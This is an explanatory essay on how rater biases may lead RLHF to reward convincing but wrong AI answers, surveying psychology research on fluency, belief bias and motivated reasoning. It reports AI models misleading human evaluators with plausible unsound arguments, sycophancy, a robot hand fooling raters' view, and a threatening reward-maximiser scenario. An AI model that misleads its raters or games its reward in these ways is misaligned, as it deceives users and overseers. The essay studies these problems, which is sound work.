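# Human susceptibility to plausible arguments and the limits of training AI on human feedback

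## The argument and the kind of training it concerns

Many AI systems are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters read a system's outputs and mark the ones they prefer, and developers then adjust the system to produce more of what the raters liked. However, people sometimes accept an unsound argument (one with a false premise or a conclusion that does not follow) because it reads well. One worry is that rewarding raters' approval may therefore teach a system to sound right, and leave it as easy to fool as the raters are.

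In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. A chatbot might argue that because the bat costs a dollar more, taking the dollar away from $1.10 leaves 10 cents for the ball. A rater with many more answers to check would probably mark this correct. But the ball costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

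### The argument in steps

1. People accept some unsound arguments.
2. Their errors are systematic: they lean the same way on the same kind of case, so collecting more judgements does not average them out.
3. Training on approval rewards whatever wins approval, sound or not.
4. So a system that learns from approval learns to be convincing, including in the cases where convincing and correct come apart.

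Hardly anyone disputes that people accept some bad arguments. The claim that their errors are systematic carries much more of the weight. If raters slipped at random, the way people mistype, their approval would be a noisy signal that still pointed towards the right answers, and developers could clean it up by hiring more raters. The bat and ball shows a different pattern. In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, 43.5% of participants answered 5 cents and 53.2% answered 10 cents. Only 3.3% gave any other number, so nearly everyone who went wrong went wrong in the same way. Pooling answers like these makes things worse. If such people voted independently between the two answers, a panel of 101 would choose 5 cents about 16% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 almost never. (They were solving the puzzle themselves, and some might have caught the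 slip in somebody else's working, so this is only a rough guide to what raters would approve.)

Real training data shows something similar. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency systematically leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Because judgements about harm may have no correct answer, this finding is weaker evidence about how raters handle arguments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, lists "fluent wrong answer is preferred" among the common errors in preference data, with fact-checking and expert raters as possible remedies.

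The statement that training on approval rewards approval is little more than a description of the method, but it does show where the argument applies. When an automatic check sets the reward, for instance by running a program or verifying a formal proof, the output does not have to convince anyone, so the argument does not directly apply.

Among a model's wrong answers, the convincing ones score higher than the clumsy ones, and training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. The final inference therefore does not require the machine to intend anything. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from robotics. Researchers used approval to train a robotic hand to grasp an object, but the raters saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to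 the object, which they could not distinguish from moving towards it.

Still, approval and correctness agree in many cases, and the same training can make a model more accurate. When a model can solve a problem, giving the correct answer is often the easiest way to appear correct. The trouble should be worst on problems that the model cannot solve and the rater cannot check, because a convincing wrong answer may then be the model's best way to earn reward.

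### Producing errors and accepting them

This could lead to two faults that are easy to confuse. A machine might write plausible but unsound arguments that people accept, or it might itself accept such arguments from others.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples of a model producing plausible arguments for wrong answers. In one, the question was how "hybrid" open-access journals differ from fully open-access ones. The correct option was that hybrid journals keep some of their articles behind a paywall. The model argued for the other option. It reasoned that hybrid journals let authors pay to open an article, that they therefore practise "green" open access, and that they therefore differ from fully open-access journals, which practise "gold". The middle step fails because green open access means depositing a copy in a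 repository and does not involve paying the journal. The human evaluator credited the argument with "reasonable logic". Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false, is closely related, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) connects it to the preference data that raters supply.

The bat-and-ball problem also illustrates acceptance. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a system that can explore several lines of reasoning and uses a scoring model to choose which to pursue. The scoring model may give the "subtract the dollar" solution a high score because its sentences fit together logically, and the search can then commit to that line and never explore the correct one.

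The argument from approval predicts fairly directly that a model will produce convincing errors, but less directly that it will accept them. A model that imitates raters' verdicts will tend to accept what raters accept, more or less by construction, but a chatbot could learn to write convincing errors and still be able to spot them in other people's work. A machine can also be gullible for reasons unrelated to approval. The explanation in the bat-and-ball case, for example, depends on wording that reads as coherent and doesn't involve raters. So a model's gullibility is not, on its own, much evidence that human feedback caused it.

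### How the training works

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text by training on a large body of writing, much of it from the web. Casper and colleagues divide the rest of the process into three steps. In the first, the model generates outputs, often two answers to the same request, and raters say which they prefer.

Human judgement is too slow and expensive to consult at every step of training, so developers next fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs raters would prefer. It gives each output a number, and developers adjust it until the outputs that raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.

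In the last step an algorithm changes the language model itself so as to raise its average score. In simplified notation, it maximises

E[ r̂(x) + λ(x) ]

where x is an output of the model, r̂(x) is the reward model's score for that output, and E is the average over the outputs that the model tends to produce. The term λ(x) is usually a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and it works as a brake on how hard training can push towards high scores. Correctness appears nowhere in the expression. It enters only so far as raters recognised it and the reward model picked it up from them.

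Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could neither write one nor state a rule for what makes it good. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) still describes RLHF as a predominant approach to aligning language models with human preferences.

### Three quantities to keep apart

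Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, what a rater concludes about it, and what the reward model predicts a rater would conclude. People tend to blur these three things when they talk casually about "reward". The programming experiment includes a concrete example of each.

The ground truth for a program was whether it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. The raters were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases of their own. In a pilot study, students like these wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters' habits with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

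The correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's was 0.63. The rule imitating the raters correlated with their verdicts almost as well, at 0.59, while true correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

This matters because a model can exploit either of two gaps. Some outputs exploit the gap between a crude automatic reward and human judgment, so they score well but look absurd to a person. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising system that learned to get high automatic scores with barely readable summaries. People reject such outputs once they see them. Other outputs exploit the gap between the rater's verdict and true correctness. These get past the raters, and may also get past developers who read a sample of outputs to check whether training went well.

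### Measuring a judge

The usual measure of this gap is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. This rate depends both on how well the judge tells sound arguments from unsound ones (discrimination) and on how readily the judge accepts arguments of any kind, so it can't separate the two on its own.

Imagine two judges who each read 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments. The lenient judge accepts 80 of the sound ones and 50 of the unsound ones. The strict judge accepts 60 and 28. Their false positive rates are 50% and 28%, which makes the lenient judge look far worse. But the lenient judge gets 130 of the 200 verdicts right and the strict judge gets 132. Psychologists often measure discrimination with a statistic written d′ ("d-prime"):

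d′ = z(share of sound arguments accepted) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. d′ is 0.842 − 0 for the lenient judge and 0.253 − (−0.583) for the strict one, which both come to about 0.84. The two judges therefore tell good arguments from bad about equally well, but the lenient one accepts arguments more readily.

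Whether credulity matters depends on the raters' task. If they approve or reject outputs one at a time, the lenient judge rewards half of the unsound arguments and the strict judge rewards a little over a quarter. If they compare two outputs, as raters in RLHF often do, a general readiness to accept outputs mostly cancels out because it favours both equally. Under the standard statistical model behind d′, either judge would prefer a sound argument to an unsound one about 72% of the time.

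Any such figure is an average over the arguments the experimenter chose. Training reinforces the arguments a judge accepts, whether or not they are sound, so a good score on an ordinary batch probably overstates how reliable the same judge would be as the source of a reward.

### Where the argument comes from

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is an early statement of the problem. Irving and Askell expected advanced systems to be capable of giving plausible answers that are wrong in ways nobody easily notices. They distinguished this from deliberate deception, because a system that learns from human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. They wrote that a randomly chosen judge might fall for convincing fallacies, and that the AI would then learn to use them.

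Irving and Askell were mainly interested in debate, a method in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. They thought that with a strong enough judge, the arguments might bring out truths the judge could not have found alone, but that with a weak one, the debater who best exploited the judge's biases might win. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates these outcomes, though they called this only an intuition, and they did not know which side of it people are on. Finding out would take experiments on people, which explains the paper's title. The UK's AI Security Institute still treats much of this as open. In *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that draws on Irving and Askell, it asks how to collect human judgements so that systematic error does as little damage as possible.

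Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a much bleaker version of the argument in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI that he first posted in June 2022. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner could explain their ratings by supposing that they reward correct answers, or that they reward answers that look correct to them. Both hypotheses predict the same ratings when raters judge well, but the second predicts the ratings better when they make mistakes. A learner that fits the data perfectly therefore ends up with a model of the raters, including their mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the reward would kill the people who assign it.

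The argument in item 20 depends heavily on the word "perfectly". Actual training uses a limited number of comparisons, penalises drift from the original model, and stops well short of any maximum. The argument does not settle whether such imperfect training brings a system closer to correctness or to the raters' psychology, because that depends on how the particular system generalises. Irving and Askell's more tentative version withstands this objection better, since they never claimed to know how the experiments would come out.

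### How strong a conclusion

People who agree with every step of the argument can still draw different conclusions from it. The most modest is that human feedback makes the error hard to avoid. On this view, better raters, more time and more careful instructions all help, and the open question is how much they help relative to their cost. Casper and colleagues treat one part of the problem this way. They class simple mistakes caused by too little time or poor attention as "tractable", meaning that developers could address them without giving up RLHF.

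A stronger conclusion is that human feedback alone cannot avoid the error, though adding something else might, such as an automatic check that does what raters cannot. Casper and colleagues put the problem that people can be misled, and their evaluations gamed, in their other class, the "fundamental" limits, which can be fully overcome only by a method that no longer counts as RLHF. They add that the line between the two classes is not sharp.

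The strongest conclusion is that no training designed by humans can avoid the error, because people choose every training signal, including automatic ones, and decide whether it worked. If a bad argument can persuade them to trust an unreliable check, the same error recurs in the choice of check. Wen and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they warn that anyone, including themselves and their readers, could be the developers who overlook a misleading model. But their warning is that the mistake is easy to make, and the strongest conclusion requires it to be unavoidable. A single field in which some check reliably catches wrong answers, however convincing people find them, would be a counterexample, though only for that field. *AGI Ruin* also stops short of this conclusion, since Yudkowsky writes that he is not claiming any of the difficulties on his list is impossible to solve in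 principle, only that nobody is on course to solve them in time and on the first critical try.

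## Why people accept unsound arguments

How avoidable these errors are depends partly on why people make them. A rater who accepts a bad argument because she is in a hurry might do better with more time, but extra time might help very little if she accepts it because the conclusion matches what she already believed. Psychologists were studying both causes long before AI was trained on human feedback, so most of the evidence comes from people judging trivia, syllogisms or news stories, and applying it to raters takes some guesswork. The evidence also points to bias in people's judgement rather than a general inability to judge. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles and found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news.

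### Ease of processing

People tend to find a statement truer when it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Clear print, simple wording and repetition all increase it. Repetition is the best studied of these, and psychologists call people's tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones the illusory truth effect.

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) first reported that repeating a statement makes people more certain it is true. College students read 60 plausible statements that few of them would have known to be true or false, and rated how certain they were about each. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) quotes a true one, that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and a false one, that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (it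 is a rodent). The students came back for two more sessions at two-week intervals, in which some of the statements were repeated. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed flat.

Repetition increased belief in both true and false statements, so it seems to make people more willing to accept a statement without making them much better or worse at telling true from false. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* fits a model of decision-making to people's response times and partly supports this reading. It attributes the effect to easier reading, a bias towards answering "true", and faster accumulation of evidence for that answer.

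The usual explanation, according to Hassan and Barber, is that statements that are easy to process are often true in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. This rule is sensible, but it misleads people when something other than truth makes a statement easy to process, such as a readable font, an easily understood voice or a rhyme. For example, people rate "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than the same saying ending in "unmasks".

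The participants in Hassan and Barber's own experiments were closer to raters than most, since they were paid workers on Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, 51 people first rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, some of which appeared once and others up to nine times. A week later they rated the truthfulness of those statements and of 50 new ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. The repeated statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76. The second encounter with a statement made the biggest difference, and each further one added less. (All the statements were in fact true, so nobody here was led into a false belief.)

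The literature as a whole supports a smaller effect than that. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal curve, a repeated statement would outscore a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The size of the effect varies a good deal from study to study.

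Some of that variation depends on what people were doing when they first saw the statement. The estimate was 0.47 when they only read it, but 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero, when they had to judge whether it was true. Raters do roughly the same kind of judging, so their work may partly protect them against the effect of statements repeated during it. But Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days. It also can't protect raters against a myth that they heard at school and that a chatbot now repeats.

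One might expect the effect to vanish when people already know the answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. Repetition made those more credible too. They then compared two models of what happens when someone judges a statement. Let K be the probability that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that fluency produces the answer "true", and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither gives an answer. The probability of accepting a false statement is then

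if knowledge comes first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

if fluency comes first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose that a person has a 90% chance of knowing that a claim is false (K) and a 50% chance of calling it true when guessing (G), and that repetition raises their chance of relying on fluency (F) from 20% to 40%. If people consult their knowledge first, the chance of accepting the falsehood rises from 6% to 7%. If they rely on fluency first, it rises from 24% to 43%. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, which suggests that using expert raters may not solve the problem.

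*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. The original knowledge-first model had a technical flaw, because nobody could estimate its fluency and guessing terms separately. It also assumed that people can refute a false statement from memory as easily as they can confirm a true one. With both problems fixed, the two models did about equally well on seven existing datasets. A new experiment with 198 online workers added blatantly implausible statements. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on true statements, 0.25 on plausible false ones and 0.17 on the implausible ones, and only the knowledge-first model fitted these results. Firm knowledge therefore seems to reduce the effect considerably without removing it. In a second experiment, however, seeing a helpful fact just before each statement made participants much better at telling true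 from false but did not shrink the effect of repetition.

### Belief bias

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers, since cats also need water. Someone who accepts the argument about roses is probably judging it by whether they believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and it can occur whenever a person already has an opinion about the conclusion.

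*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports the classic experiments, in which people judged whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. Both the valid and the invalid arguments included some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. One invalid argument with a believable conclusion was roughly this: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. One valid argument had the unbelievable conclusion that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives the following acceptance rates, which match one of the three experiments.

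| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 8% |

The 92% for invalid arguments is extreme. Averaged over all three experiments, people accepted 89% of valid and 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 56% and 10% when it was not. Even on these averages, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Logic also had a large effect, which Evans and colleagues describe as equally substantial. The basic finding has held up well. For example, Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people and found them slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

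Validity also seems to matter more when the conclusion is unbelievable. On average, people accepted valid arguments 46 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 18 points more often when it was believable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the "selective scrutiny" account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion hard to believe. On the other account, they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Evans and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud, and the recordings give selective scrutiny some support. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* recounts that belief had the most influence on participants who began with the conclusion,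 and that those who began with the premises reasoned better.

If the selective scrutiny account were right, people would be worse at telling good arguments from bad when the conclusion is believable, because they would hardly check those arguments. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that acceptance rates do not show this. Imagine a judge whose ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones stays constant, at a d′ of 1, but who is more willing to accept believable conclusions. When conclusions are unbelievable, she might accept 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. When they are believable, she might accept 97% and 80%, a gap of 17 points. The gap shrinks because she has become more lenient, even though she is just as sensitive to logic as before.

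The 1983 averages don't establish whether people are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is believable. The simple formula for d′, a measure of this ability, gives about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, but it assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in how strong they seem. If the valid ones vary more, a judge with constant discrimination could produce all four acceptance rates. Dube, Rotello and Heit therefore collected new data and asked people how confident they were in each verdict. This let them trace how acceptance of both valid and invalid arguments rises as a judge becomes more lenient. They concluded that believability makes people more lenient but doesn't change their ability to discriminate.

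Critics replied that the curve has a different shape when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments, and that an older model then fits well. But much of the later work has favoured leniency as at least the main effect. *The neural correlates of belief bias* reports that Trippas and colleagues (2013) always found a change in leniency, but found a change in accuracy only with higher cognitive ability, complex arguments and unlimited time. This suggests that belief mostly affects how readily a hurried rater accepts an argument.

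A general readiness to accept arguments mostly cancels out when a rater compares two outputs, but belief bias is leniency towards particular conclusions. If one answer concludes that the ball costs 10 cents and the other that it costs 5, the rater may be lenient towards only one of them. Whether this happens depends on how belief bias works. A believable conclusion could lower the standard that an argument has to meet, or it could make the argument itself seem stronger. If it only lowers the standard, a rater who picks the stronger of two arguments should be largely unaffected. If it makes the argument seem stronger, the believable answer has an advantage in every comparison. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) examines both explanations and favours the lower standard.

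Belief bias leads people to judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion. This is a mistake about validity, but believability is often a good guide to whether a conclusion is true. Developers usually want raters to pick the correct answer, so raters are right to count a believable conclusion in an answer's favour. Doing so leads to errors on questions where many people share the same wrong belief.

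### Surface signs of quality

A rater who has no opinion about the conclusion and cannot follow the argument can still notice whether it seems to come from someone who knows the subject. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested how much one such sign of expertise can improve people's opinion of a bad explanation. They described psychological findings to 81 adults with no training in neuroscience and asked how satisfying they found an explanation of each. Some explanations were good, and others just restated the finding. For half of the participants, the explanations also included an irrelevant remark about the brain.

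One of the findings was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The version with neuroscience cited brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, then repeated the same explanation. On a scale from −3 to +3, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, while ratings of good ones barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.90. The addition therefore narrowed the gap between good and bad explanations. It also impressed students partway through a neuroscience course, but not experts.

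*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) replicated the basic result in a series of experiments with 385 students. The neuroscience made good explanations more appealing as well as bad ones, which looks more like general leniency than a specific weakness for bad arguments. Adding pictures of brain scans to the text had no further effect. This fits with *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013), which found that such pictures have little or no effect on their own. People seem to be impressed by the words, which is a problem when they rate a language model's answers.

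The best-known account of when people rely on signs like these is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. It describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the arguments and change their minds if the arguments seem strong. On the peripheral route they respond to something simpler, such as the speaker's credentials or the sheer number of arguments. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think the message through. If they don't care about the issue, or lack the time or knowledge to assess it, the peripheral route takes over. (The two are ends of a scale, and most people in most situations do some of each.)

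In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 students a recording in favour of a new final examination for all undergraduates. Some students heard that the exam might begin the following year, and others that it might begin in ten years. The recording gave either strong or weak arguments, and the experimenters attributed it either to a commission of education experts or to a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the supposed source.

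A later experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, is even closer to the rater's situation. They gave students either three or nine arguments. When the issue did not affect the students, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if all nine were weak, but when it did, adding weak arguments made the case less persuasive. A long answer full of weak points should therefore be most persuasive to a reader who has little reason to care about the issue.

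Attempts to replicate the model's findings have had mixed results. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) tested a related prediction at twenty universities, that people who enjoy thinking respond more to argument quality than people who don't. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but enjoyment of thinking made no difference to this effect. In *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications*, Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) objected that the procedure had departed from the original in important ways, and they found the predicted difference when they reversed those changes. The broad claim that people who don't think hard rely on easier signs remains reasonably well supported, but the mixed results suggest caution about predicting who will think hard or screening raters with a personality questionnaire.

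Fluency may also affect which route people take. In *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, Garcia-Marques and Mackie showed people strong or weak arguments. People new to the content changed their attitudes more in response to the strong arguments, but those already familiar with the message through unrelated repetition responded no differently to strong and weak ones. Besides making the message seem truer, familiarity appears to have reduced how much people checked it, which would make them worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones as well as more likely to accept either.

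### Motivated reasoning and confirmation bias

Sometimes people accept a bad argument because they want its conclusion to be true. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the standard review of this idea, Ziva Kunda argued that people look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and tend to give up the conclusion if they can't find one. Their wishes affect which memories they search and which rules of inference they apply. A plausible but unsound argument gives them a justification they don't have to construct themselves.

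In *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992), students demanded more evidence for an unwelcome medical result than for a welcome one. They tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly led to disease later in life. The test strip was ordinary coloured paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The students facing bad news waited about half a minute longer before accepting the result, and about half of them rechecked it, for example by dipping the strip again, compared with fewer than a fifth of the other students.

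Confirmation bias is a broader tendency to seek out or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks, whether or not one wants it to be true. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "numbers going up in twos", tried 8, 10, 12, heard that it fitted, and announced their guess. The rule was any three increasing numbers, and only six students reached it without first announcing a wrong one. The students had no reason to want the rule to be about twos. Klayman and Ha argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that testing cases one expects to work is often sensible, but fails in this task because the true rule is so much broader than the guess. A rater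 who tries a program only on simple inputs, as many student raters did in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, may miss its bugs in much the same way.

It is harder to separate wishes from beliefs on political questions. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the methods, so each research design supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others. Students still thought the study that supported their view was better conducted. They also reported that their views had become more extreme.

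The second result has held up less well than the first. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found little sign that unwelcome evidence strengthens the views it contradicts. On average, people moved a little toward the position the evidence supported.

There is also a serious objection to calling even the first result motivated. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks that half of all studies are sound and report the truth, and that the other half are flawed and come out either way at random. By Bayes' rule, she should then put the chance that a study is flawed at 83% if it contradicts her view and 36% if it supports it. Reading the contrary study should also lower her confidence in her view from 90% to 75%. So a dispassionate reader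 would rate the unwelcome study as much more likely to be flawed, while still moving towards its conclusion. In *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that people's politics and their prior beliefs usually go together, so the standard experiments cannot show which one causes the result. The objection applies to the saliva test as well, since a healthy student has reason to be surprised by a sign of disease.

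One claim in this literature is that intelligence makes people more likely to accept unsound arguments. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. In one version, 223 people who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while among those who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did worse than nothing, since 75% of users improved, against 84% of the others. Someone who looked only at the largest number, 223, would wrongly conclude that the cream works. Participants who were good with numbers got this right more often, as one would expect.

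Other participants saw the same figures labeled as results on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. These participants did better when the right answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 45 percentage points among those who were good with numbers and about 25 among those who were not. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people used their skill to see through the tempting argument only when they disliked its conclusion.

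Two later studies did not find that extra effect of numeracy: *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) and *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). The simpler finding, that people do better when the right answer is congenial, is better supported, though the objection about prior beliefs applies to it too. So there is little reason to fear that recruiting raters who are more numerate would make their judgements more partisan.

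The dispute about motives matters for training because it affects which raters are likely to make these errors. If people make them because they want a conclusion to be true, developers could avoid most of the errors by hiring raters who do not care about the answer. But if prior beliefs alone can cause them, even raters with no stake will scrutinise surprising answers more than expected ones.

### Which mechanisms should reach a paid rater

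The table concerns a rater who has a few minutes per answer, no special knowledge of the subject and no stake in which answer is right. No experiment described here compared the mechanisms in such a person, so the table is an inference from what triggers each mechanism.

Caring more about accuracy might not remove the effect of fluency. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the illusory truth effect persists when people have an incentive to be accurate, and their own analysis found that the effect was about the same size whether people had five seconds or unlimited time to judge a statement. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* found that a prompt meant to motivate people didn't change the effect either. Changes to the job should do more to reduce people's reliance on signs of quality, since the two-route model predicts that people rely on these signs less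 when they have the time, knowledge and motivation to think.

A rater with no stake in the answer may still want to finish quickly, especially if she is paid per item. That gives her a mild motive to accept a tidy, confident answer, because it lets her move on. On political and moral questions, she probably isn't neutral to begin with.

| Mechanism | Should it affect this rater? | What would probably reduce it |
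|---|---|---|
| Ease of processing | Yes, though the effect of repetition is small on average | Firm knowledge of the subject |
| Belief bias | Yes, whenever the rater expects a particular answer | Checking the premises before looking at the conclusion |
| Surface signs of quality | Yes, and perhaps more than the others, since lack of time, expertise and stake all encourage it | More time, expertise and reason to care |
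| Confirmation bias | Yes, since it needs only a first guess | Testing cases that could prove the guess wrong |
| Motivated reasoning | Little on neutral questions, more on political or moral ones | Raters with no preferred answer |

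## How well people tell sound arguments from unsound ones

The experiments on fluency and belief bias show how people go wrong, but not how often. They probably make people look more gullible than they usually are, because psychologists who study an error pick materials that bring it out. Some psychologists think people are quite hard to fool. If they are right, raters' approval may be a decent thing to train AI on, and the known biases would cause trouble mainly in unusual cases.

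### The case against gullibility

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, start from a conflict of interest between speakers and listeners. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to have some effect on them, and a false message may do that best. If listeners believed everything they heard, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worth the trouble. Because people still rely constantly on what others tell them, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must be good enough at deciding whom and what to trust for communication to be worthwhile on average. They call the mental mechanisms responsible epistemic vigilance.

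People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a good deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk confidently among strangers, but they keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people automatically believe what they hear and can reject it only afterwards. His participants read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false definitions as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson, Simmons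 and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance.

This is a good defence of people in general but a weaker one of raters. Vigilance takes effort, and on this account people put very little of it into checking information that doesn't affect their own lives. A rater checking an answer about contract law for a stranger may be in much the same position as Gilbert's participants. The evolutionary argument also shows, at most, that vigilance works well enough against the speakers people have usually dealt with. A model trained on approval differs from them because training has selected its outputs for their effect on listeners, over far more attempts than any person gets.

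Hugo Mercier, a co-author of *Epistemic Vigilance*, extended the argument beyond laboratory studies in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017). He reviewed evidence on propaganda, political campaigns, advertising, religious proselytising and rumours, and concluded that they change far fewer minds than people tend to assume, especially when acting on the new belief would hurt the person who holds it. People do pick up false beliefs from others, but Mercier thinks this is mostly because the message fits what they already believe, and only rarely because they defer too much to the speaker.

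That distinction matters a lot for worries about demagogues but less for worries about a training signal, because errors that fit what most raters already believe are systematic. Mercier could be right that people are not gullible, in his sense of being too deferential, and the argument from approval could still hold.

### Other people's arguments

Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose in *Why do humans reason?* that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. This would explain why people who reason alone so often collect support for their first guess. Someone trying to persuade others has little use for objections to her own case and can leave the other side to find them. Mercier writes in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* that these biases make reasoning hazardous for an individual, but can be a sensible division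 of labour when people argue with each other.

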